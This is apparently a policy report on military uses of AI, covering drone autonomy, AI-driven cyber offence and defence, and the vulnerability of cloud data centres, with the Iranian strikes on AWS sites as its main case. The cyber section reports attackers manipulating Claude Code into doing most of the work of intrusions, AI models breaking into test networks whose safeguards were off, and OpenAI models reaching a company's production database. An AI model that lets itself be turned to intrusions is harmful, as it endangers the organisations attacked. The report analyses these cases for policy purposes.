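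The airpower analyst Justin Bronk doubts that Ukraine is a good guide to other wars. Bronk argues in Foreign Affairs that small drones are so effective there partly because neither side controls the air and both have lost the armoured units they would need for large manoeuvres. The two armies have been fighting over fixed lines since 2023. A military that could bomb drone workshops and launch sites from the air might face far fewer drones.

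### Autonomy against Chinese numbers

The case for American autonomous drones around Taiwan is that better drones could make up for smaller numbers. An FPV drone with a range of 30 kilometres cannot cross the strait, but defenders on the island could use it against landing craft. Longer-range drones would have to find ships on their own after China had jammed the drones' control links and GPS. A small AI model can recognise a ship on open water more easily than a camouflaged gun in a wood.

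Some Chinese military writers favour quantity. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) analyses a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, that proposes winning with huge swarms of cheap drones. The article relies on Lanchester's square law, an early twentieth-century formula in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side outnumbered three to one would need units nine times as effective to be equal. By this formula, the fivefold improvement from guidance would offset a disadvantage in numbers of only about 2.2 to one.

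However, the square law assumes that surviving units keep firing, and a one-way drone can hit only once. The number of hits is therefore the number of drones launched multiplied by the share that arrive, so a fivefold advantage in guidance would offset being outnumbered five to one. This is better for the American side than the square law, but a fivefold advantage is unlikely, because the fivefold figure compares guided drones with unguided ones and China can make guidance modules too. If 80 per cent of American drones and 60 per cent of Chinese ones arrived, the American advantage would offset being outnumbered by only 1.3 to one.

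The United States would therefore need an advantage that China could not quickly match, such as a working drone swarm or a greater willingness to let machines act alone. Joshua Arostegui, an American specialist on the PLA, told Segye Ilbo columnist Bill Gertz that if American and allied forces delegate more to their drones, they "may possess a decisive speed advantage" over a PLA slowed by political oversight.

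### Civilian drones and Party control

"Influence of Unmanned Warfare on Political Work and Our Responses", a 30-page PLA study from 2025, discusses the oversight that Arostegui has in mind. Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng, who wrote it, expect unmanned warfare to become a primary form of combat and want the Communist Party to keep control of the armed forces as that happens. The US Army has translated the study, which Gertz describes in Segye Ilbo.

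Zhao and Zhang propose mobilising China's civilian industry on a large scale, with millions of civilian drones. They say civilian drones, electric aircraft and self-driving vehicles need "only minor modifications" for battlefield use. Manufacturers' technicians would join combat units, and civilian volunteers would help with reconnaissance and intelligence analysis. Gertz presents assassinating enemy generals with drones as part of the PLA's plans, but the passage he quotes describes it as something China's adversaries are likely to do.

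The mobilisation plan is plausible for scouting, because both armies in Ukraine already use Chinese hobby drones for that. It is harder to believe that minor modifications would be enough for attacks under heavy jamming. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements, but Russian jamming still defeated it in 2022 because it could not change frequencies. Two officers wrote the plan, and nothing in it shows that the PLA has organised such a mobilisation.

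PLA writers disagree with the PLA's purchasing offices about how much to leave to machines. The Decoder reports that CSET researchers found requests for swarms that could identify, track and attack targets independently. But McCauley notes that PLA writers on the subject keep insisting on human control, which could limit what such swarms may do. War on the Rocks cites a 2025 Chinese article for the view that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war.

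Xi Jinping's purges of the high command make the question harder to settle. In January 2026 the defence ministry put the last two top commanders with substantial operational experience under investigation. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East partly contradict what the PLA had believed about unmanned warfare, but that officers now take a professional and personal risk if they depart from existing policy. About 60 per cent of the senior officials Xi has purged came from the operational side, where new ideas about fighting would normally start.

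Distrust of officers could also push China towards more autonomy, since a drone cannot disobey or defect. The American advantage that Arostegui describes is not guaranteed either. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase vague enough to let commanders delegate a great deal or very little. In a war, either government could quickly loosen its rules, but units that had not trained with autonomous swarms would still have to learn when to trust them.

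## Cyber operations

A better AI model probably becomes a military capability faster in cyber operations than anywhere else. The product is software, so it needs no airframe or batteries. Testing is largely automatic, because an attack on a copy of the target either works or fails, and the model can use each failure to improve its next attempt. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and helps protect American military ones, was already using it. If both countries can deploy a new model within weeks, the gap between their deployed models is almost as large as the gap between their laboratories.

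### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider do things the designers never intended. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then work out how to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these steps, vulnerability discovery and exploit development, as separate skills, and an AI model can be much better at one than the other. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

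AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws by reading far more code than people can and picking out suspicious passages. To develop an exploit, it proposes a way to use a flaw, tries it and learns from the result. Two companies that tested Mythos Preview found that it could also combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

Like attackers, defenders need to find software flaws, but they also have to fix them. A model can draft corrected code and run the program's tests to check that nothing else has broken. Defenders must then install the correction, or patch, on every machine that runs the program. AI helps less with this step, since installing a patch may require taking a power station's controls or a ship's network out of service.

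### How capable the models are

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to about 40 organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Members could use the model to scan their own networks and fix flaws before they became public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*.

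Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, to estimate how large the advance was. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That figure compares the model with the industry's earlier pace, so it does not measure the American lead over China.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a data-transfer program that AI tools had already checked several times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are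 fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws matter.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can break into a whole network without human help. One of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and weak defences. It contains a planted 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the route.

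AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network in every run they completed.

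| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (US) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (China) | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (US) | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (US) | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price a government could attack thousands of networks for less than the cost of one Tomahawk missile.

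Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports several test conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though without login details. One standard Windows protection was off, the patches dated from before September, and the network had no real users or cloud services.

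AISI therefore measured what a model can do once inside a network that nobody is guarding. An attacker would also have to get in and either evade a security team or act before it could respond, both of which would be difficult against a serious military target. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into hardened organisations. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of those networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

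Tests on real products also show large gains. The security firm Irregular sets models challenges on actual software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

How far China trails depends on the cyber skill being tested. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it almost seven months behind at attacking whole networks. Kimi K3 then completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but with a lower success rate.

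The American advantage looks largest in exploit development. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to The Decoder, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a complete exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20. GLM-5.2's 21 per cent on CAISI's similar Chrome test probably reflects credit for partial progress, which is of little use to an attacker.

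AISI's estimates of the pace of improvement give a rough idea of how much a lead of a few months adds to a model's cyber capability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the previous estimate was eight months. A model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long at the faster rate, or about 1.8 times as long at the slower rate.

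### What governments and their hackers have done

The NSA first used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Financial Times later reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model for offensive use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says it is unclear whether those engineers take part in live operations.

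In the tests on American systems, Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, an official told the Associated Press, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a much-repeated exaggeration at a hearing in June, saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours and attributing this to the head of the NSA. Finley (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official's version is still alarming, since these are some of the best-protected systems in the country.

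By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the US military's defences and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes a former senior official who said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Officials described tests of what Mythos could do against highly protected foreign networks, but none said it had broken into one.

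Chinese hackers have used an American model too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the intrusions. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company runs the service that the hackers used, so it is well placed to describe how they used it, but outsiders have less evidence for judging who they worked for.

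That campaign is evidence that a country's rivals can also benefit from its lead in AI models. A rival's intelligence service can pay to use the leader's model if the developer sells access to the public and fails to recognise the customer. Restricting access to Mythos prevented this for the strongest model, at least for a time.

More recent attackers have mostly managed without the best models. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI models through the stages of an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI found attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. One campaign tried to reach more than 2,250 organisations through a backup supplier, and Microsoft attributed it to a group aligned with China. Researchers have confirmed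 at least 162 victims, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

The PLA has sought DeepSeek for a cyber training range in its purchasing notices, but none of this establishes that the PLA itself attacks with AI. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports the NCSC's finding that Russian hackers have also been retraining open models for their own intelligence needs. A model months behind the frontier is evidently good enough to use against many targets, and a lead matters most against the well-defended ones.

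### What a lead of a few months could buy

The leader can use its head start to repair its own systems and to break into the rival's. How much the repairs help depends on how fast it installs patches. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in the leader's military networks, and the rival gets an equally good model seven months later. If staff fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, 1,000 × 0.5^(7/*h*) flaws will still be open when the rival catches up.

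| Time to fix half the flaws | Flaws open after a 7-month lead | Flaws open after a 3.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 88 |
| 3 months | 198 | 445 |
| 6 months | 445 | 667 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the formula depends only on the ratio of the lead to the repair time, so patching twice as fast helps as much as doubling the lead. An intruder may need only one flaw, and a military that takes six months to fix half its flaws would still have nearly half of them after seven months.

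The NCSC expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber ability during 2027. This gives defenders limited time to prepare, but also limits how long the leader can attack with better tools than anyone else has.

The leader's aim of protecting its own systems also conflicts with its aim of breaking into its rival's. American and Chinese organisations run some of the same software, so a patch that protects an American base may also close a way into a Chinese ministry. Keeping the flaw secret preserves the way in, but leaves American systems open to attack if the rival finds the same flaw. Better models make secrecy riskier because they shorten the time until somebody else finds the flaw.

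An intruder who gets into a rival's systems early and stays hidden could keep that access after the AI lead is gone. But the rival may notice the intrusion and end it, or may cut off access by patching software or replacing a machine, even by accident during routine maintenance. A commander who plans to disrupt Chinese logistics on the first day of a war over Taiwan can't be sure that a route found in March will still work in October. Breaking into the most sensitive targets, such as nuclear command systems or a rival's AI projects, would carry a much greater risk of escalation.

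The side that is behind in AI can also carry out cyber operations without waiting for better models. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. An American lead in AI would not remove any access those hackers still have, unless defenders used their better tools to search for it.

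### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers have the advantage of speed because they can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders have to prepare a patch and install it everywhere. In some ARTEX attacks, intruders went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Epoch AI's review found the clearest improvement in exploit development, which attackers need more than defenders do. This gives some support to those who expect attackers to gain more.

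Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and AI developers can give them the best models first. In Britain, two pilot schemes using frontier AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The curl result suggests that repeated searches can leave little to find in a well-maintained program, but most software gets far less attention than curl.

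One real attack shows how hard it is to judge how well attackers and defenders perform. In summer 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face fended them off with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. But ITPro reported that OpenAI admitted its models had gained access to Hugging Face's production database.

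The need for skilled people may limit both attackers and defenders. Early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 said that getting the most from such models still required human work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In Zero Energy, the newest models needed no help to attack an unguarded network, which is evidence against such a limit on attacks of that kind. Repair still requires people, since someone has to decide which systems can safely go offline and for how long.

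The evidence best supports a third view, that the gains go to whoever modernises old systems fastest. In its 2026 review of 337 incidents, the NCSC found that most successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches. None of the AI use it observed had produced a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI in defence, and those with old technology to become more attractive targets. It also doubts that manual patching can keep up with automated discovery of flaws, and wants software designs that prevent whole classes of them. Replacing old software takes years, and until then attackers will probably have the advantage over organisations that are slow to change.

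A US lead in models could protect the NSA while leaving much of the country exposed. In April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, did not have access to Mythos. It had also lost more than a third of its staff, Axios reported. China's ministries and utilities may be just as slow to modernise, but they publish much less about their weaknesses. Outsiders therefore can't say with confidence which country would suffer more from an exchange of cyber attacks.

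## Dependence on commercial clouds and data centres

Amazon hosts the Pentagon's Maven software in its own data centres, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, and Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, on a commercial cloud. A cloud is computing that customers rent over a network instead of buying the machines. The largest sellers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run very large data centres and are called hyperscale cloud providers. A military that relies on them can lose access to its AI if a fire or drone strike damages a data centre or a cable is cut.

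### Why armed forces rent computing

Governments began renting computing from commercial providers well before today's AI models existed. The US government's Cloud First initiative encouraged agencies to stop maintaining their own servers (WTOP News, *The cloud revolution*, 2026). In 2013 the CIA signed a ten-year contract with Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), worth a reported $600 million. According to The Strategist's *Top secret cloud and AI loomerism*, this made the United States the first member of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to have a top-secret cloud.

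Frontier models give militaries two more reasons to rent computing power. Training one takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, and technology companies buy most of those chips. American developers also usually release new models first on their own servers or a cloud partner's, so a military customer has to use those servers or wait for a copy on a government network. Israel's armed forces turned to Amazon partly because Amazon's AI services were more effective than the government's own, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

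Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Maven's users once consumed 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second. If one eight-chip server could handle 2,000 tokens a second (an assumption for illustration), that load would require 116 servers, or fewer than 1,000 chips. The Pentagon could buy that many, but demand would jump in a crisis, and it would still need the developer to supply the model.

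### What each failure does to a military user

A military user of a cloud model depends on several layers at once, and each fails in its own way.

| Layer | Example of a failure | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | A strike on generators or chillers | The site shuts down, even if the servers are intact |
| Building | Blast, fire or flooding | The site is out for months, and work has to move elsewhere |
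| Chips | No new deliveries from Taiwan | Current work continues, but repairs and expansion stop |
| Network | A cut cable or a jammed radio link | The model still runs, but the user can't reach it |
| Cloud software | A faulty update or an intrusion | Distant sites can fail at the same moment |
| Model | The supplier withdraws or changes it | Staff have to install and test another model |
| Data | Destruction or tampering | The model has nothing to analyse, or gives wrong answers |

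A software fault can disrupt cloud services over a wider area than a drone strike. Earlier software problems at AWS caused outages around the world, whereas the disruption from Iran's first strikes on AWS data centres seems to have stayed local, as Kelvin Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*. Data tampering may be the most dangerous failure for a military headquarters, because the systems still appear to work.

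### Four suppliers and separate networks

The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Since 2022 it has let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total over ten years. The Pentagon has placed more than $3.9 billion of orders, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced orders with all four companies, partly to reduce "single point dependencies".

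The four suppliers cannot easily take over from one another, because engineers build an application around one company's databases, login system and tools, and moving it takes work. If AWS failed, Maven's users could switch to Google only if somebody had already built a copy there and kept its data current. The contract that will replace JWCC includes data transfer and portability among its seven tasks to make such moves easier. MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract* puts the contract's value at up to $21.6 billion over ten years. The agency in charge expects to award it between July and September 2027, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*.

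Classified work runs on separate clouds, which the Pentagon grades by "impact level". According to DefenseScoop (2026), level 6 is the standard for classified data and level 7 covers top-secret and other highly sensitive information. Many of these clouds come from the same large companies that sell public cloud services, but they run on separate hardware. This keeps out a hacker who has broken into the public side, but it also delays new models, since someone has to approve and install each one again on the classified side, where fewer chips may be available.

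The Pentagon admitted eight companies to its classified networks on 1 May 2026, but some may not have been ready to start. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorisation, and Obis (2026), in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, found it unclear when the models would become available there. The Pentagon therefore had agreements with eight suppliers instead of one, but perhaps not yet more working models.

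Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, ordered a study on 27 October 2026 of how the Pentagon can adopt commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board will carry it out. An earlier Pentagon advisory board had recommended large-scale cloud computing, according to Defense One (2026).

Many of the study's questions are basic, such as what buildings and networks a supplier needs, how its staff get accounts, how it reaches customers' data, and whether one security approval could serve all the armed services and intelligence agencies. The board had to start by 26 November and has 12 months to finish. If the Pentagon still needs answers to these questions, commercial AI on its classified networks is probably far from routine, despite its 30-day target for new models.

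### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed-136 drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A nearby drone strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Just Security calls the attacks unprecedented and perhaps the first on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict. RUSI places the first strikes before sunrise, but an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media gives the time as about 4.30 am Pacific time, or 4.30 pm in the UAE.

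The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. For the first 24 hours, Amazon said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that also went offline. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 AWS services failed or ran badly.

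People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery apps. The ride-hailing service Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial firms soon recovered. EnterpriseAM's staff moved their website to AWS servers elsewhere and restored the missing data by hand from their own copies.

Amazon's facilities took far longer to recover. On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond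 recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent.

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iranian forces had struck the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The stated reason seems odd, although an attacker might learn something from which services failed after a strike. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. They suggest that Iran wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and warn supporters of the US military. Iran may also have chosen data centres because they were easy targets. They are large, fragile and lack their own air defences, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech.

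The US military has not said whether the strikes affected its work, and Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. A serious loss of military data is unlikely because American rules require cloud companies to store the Pentagon's data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official authorises an exception. If the military used the Gulf sites at all, Just Security's analysts think it more likely did so to run AI close to the fighting, which reduces delay. They found no public report of such use.

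Published accounts disagree about what AWS runs for American forces. The Georgia Tech article says that military requests to Claude usually go to a secure AWS cloud for secret data, while *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* says AWS runs the unclassified version. American strikes continued at a high pace after 1 March. This is consistent with little or no military effect, but the evidence is weak because computing probably did not limit the pace.

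### Whether Iran aimed at Bahrain

It is unclear whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain data centre on 1 March. AWS described a strike "in close proximity", and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. Just Security could not tell whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else. The only direct evidence of intent is Iran's claim, and Iran had a reason to present a near miss as a success.

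The evidence of intent is much stronger for April, and deliberate targeting is very likely. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened American technology companies by name. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike on 1 April hit the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that manages AWS systems in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility but did not name Amazon. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 2 April they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai. AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain that month, which took the whole region offline.

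Two other incidents provide little further evidence. Amazon blamed drone activity for a disruption in Bahrain on 23 March but gave no details of any damage (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but nobody could independently verify this (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). AWS's announcement in September does not confirm the claim either, since the region had been offline since April.

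Iran's data centres came under attack too. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

### Why the backups failed together

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". Each zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, and is within 100 kilometres of the region's other zones. If one zone fails, the others take over. This works well against accidents such as the 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg, which knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026).

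The design assumes that zones fail independently. Suppose each of three zones is out of service 1 per cent of the time. With *p* as the chance that any one zone is down, the chance that two or more are down at once is:

**3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%**

An enemy can hit several zones in the same raid. Suppose accidents never happen, but the region is under attack 1 per cent of the time, and during an attack each zone has a 50 per cent chance of being out of service. Each zone is then down 0.5 per cent of the time, half as often as in the first case, but two or more are down together 0.5 per cent of the time, about 17 times as often. The past reliability of single sites is therefore a poor guide to how well a region will survive a war.

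The surviving zones may also lack the capacity to take over. If three zones normally run at two-thirds of their capacity, any two can carry the full load, but one alone can carry only half. In the UAE, the first strikes disabled two of the three. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that customers' standard recovery plans failed as a result, and that customers are responsible for their own remote backups. AWS said in September that the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

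Moving the zones further apart would slow communication between them. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes one millisecond over 100 kilometres and 50 milliseconds over 5,000. A database that waits for a second site to confirm every change can tolerate a one-millisecond delay more easily than a 50-millisecond one, so distant copies usually lag slightly behind. A headquarters that switched to a distant copy could lose the latest updates, which matters if the targets are moving ships.

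### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a protected civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but Just Security's analysts say the test binds them as customary law.

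An Amazon data centre can be a lawful target only if that particular building serves the armed forces, or an attacker has good grounds to expect that it will. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough. A centre that stores intelligence or runs targeting software would pass this first part of the legal test, while one that holds only a civilian agency's personnel records would not. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre if it was unsure how the centre was used. The strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but too little information is public for a firm judgement.

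Many commercial data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Military use can make the whole building a lawful target, but the attacker must still avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States and Israel hold that this harm does not include damage to civilian servers inside the building, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. The Committee also holds that the attacker should use a more precise method, such as a cyber operation, if one is feasible.

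On either view, foreseeable harm outside the building counts, such as injuries to patients when a hospital loses a critical system. Losing access to a bank account generally does not count unless it leads to physical harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also raises the questions of whether the data itself can be a lawful target and whether a data centre's staff might lose their protection by taking part in hostilities.

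If the same military data is stored at several sites, destroying one gains an attacker little, so civilian harm there is harder to justify legally. But spreading military work over more commercial sites gives an enemy an argument for attacking more of them. Militaries have a duty to take feasible steps to separate their data from civilian services. RUSI's analysts point out that outsiders can rarely tell who uses a given data centre, because cloud companies do not publish the locations of customers' work and can move it between sites.

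### Chips, cables and foreign engineers

A war over Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips for American data centres. The island's chip factories need a steady supply of power, materials and spare parts, and Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. China could therefore stop production with a blockade, without attacking the factories. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which reduces this exposure but does not remove it.

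Existing data centres would keep running if the Taiwanese factories were lost. If 5 per cent of a country's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, 86 per cent would still work after three years. The greater loss would be in growth, because a country that had planned to double its compute every year would by then have only about 11 per cent of the compute it had planned. A short war would depend mainly on chips already in place, while the longer contest to build better models would depend on new ones. China's own chip supply would suffer too, perhaps more.

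Cables are another weak point. Kahn reports that seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were both in conflict zones. American forces near Taiwan would need links across the Pacific to reach data centres in the United States, and satellites carry much less data than cables.

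Enemy jamming can also cut the final link, from a headquarters to its forward units. The draft terms for JWCC's successor therefore call for AI that keeps working with a poor connection or none, on equipment that soldiers can carry, mount on vehicles or deploy as small modular data centres.

People with authorised access pose a different kind of risk. In July 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The engineers did not have security clearances. They told cleared American staff, known as "digital escorts", how to fix problems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. Many escorts lacked the skill to judge whether an instruction was safe.

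The arrangement lasted about a decade. ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft submitted to the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers, although the company maintained that it had told the government about them. Microsoft promised in July 2025 to stop using engineers in China for this work. In September the Pentagon banned its suppliers from using staff based there and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The reporting showed that spying or sabotage had been possible, but not that either had occurred. It also showed that the Pentagon had not known who was maintaining its systems, a weakness that missile defences and backups would not address.

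### China's isolated networks

The PLA prefers to run open-weight models on isolated networks. This avoids some of these problems, since a unit doesn't need a commercial cloud or a cable to another country to use such a model.

Isolated computing systems need more chips than shared ones. Suppose ten units each need 16 chips at their busiest but only four on average. If every unit has its own isolated system, they need 160 chips. If they share one system and their busy periods rarely coincide, they may need little more than 40, plus a reserve. The PLA's isolated systems therefore add to demand for advanced chips, which China has fewer of than the United States. The United States also needs extra chips for its classified clouds, but it has more to spare.

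Isolation would not protect China's data centres from missiles. The PLA's domestic sites may be safer than Amazon's in the Gulf because an American attack on the Chinese mainland would risk a much larger war, but that safety depends on American restraint. Chinese companies could also quickly lose access to the chips they rent abroad if a war began.

### What protection would cost

Dispersal protects best against a local attack. Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services during Russian bombardment, and RUSI's analysts cite this as evidence for moving work between countries when necessary. Estonia keeps a "data embassy", a copy of government data outside its territory. Storing a second copy is fairly cheap, but keeping enough spare chips to take over all the work at once could nearly double the hardware needed. Governments also have to let sensitive data leave the country and trust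 the country that hosts it.

A developer can run copies of a model in many separate places, but the chips for a large training run need very fast connections to each other, so they are usually kept close together. Destroying a training centre would delay the next model without disabling the current one, because copies of it could keep running elsewhere.

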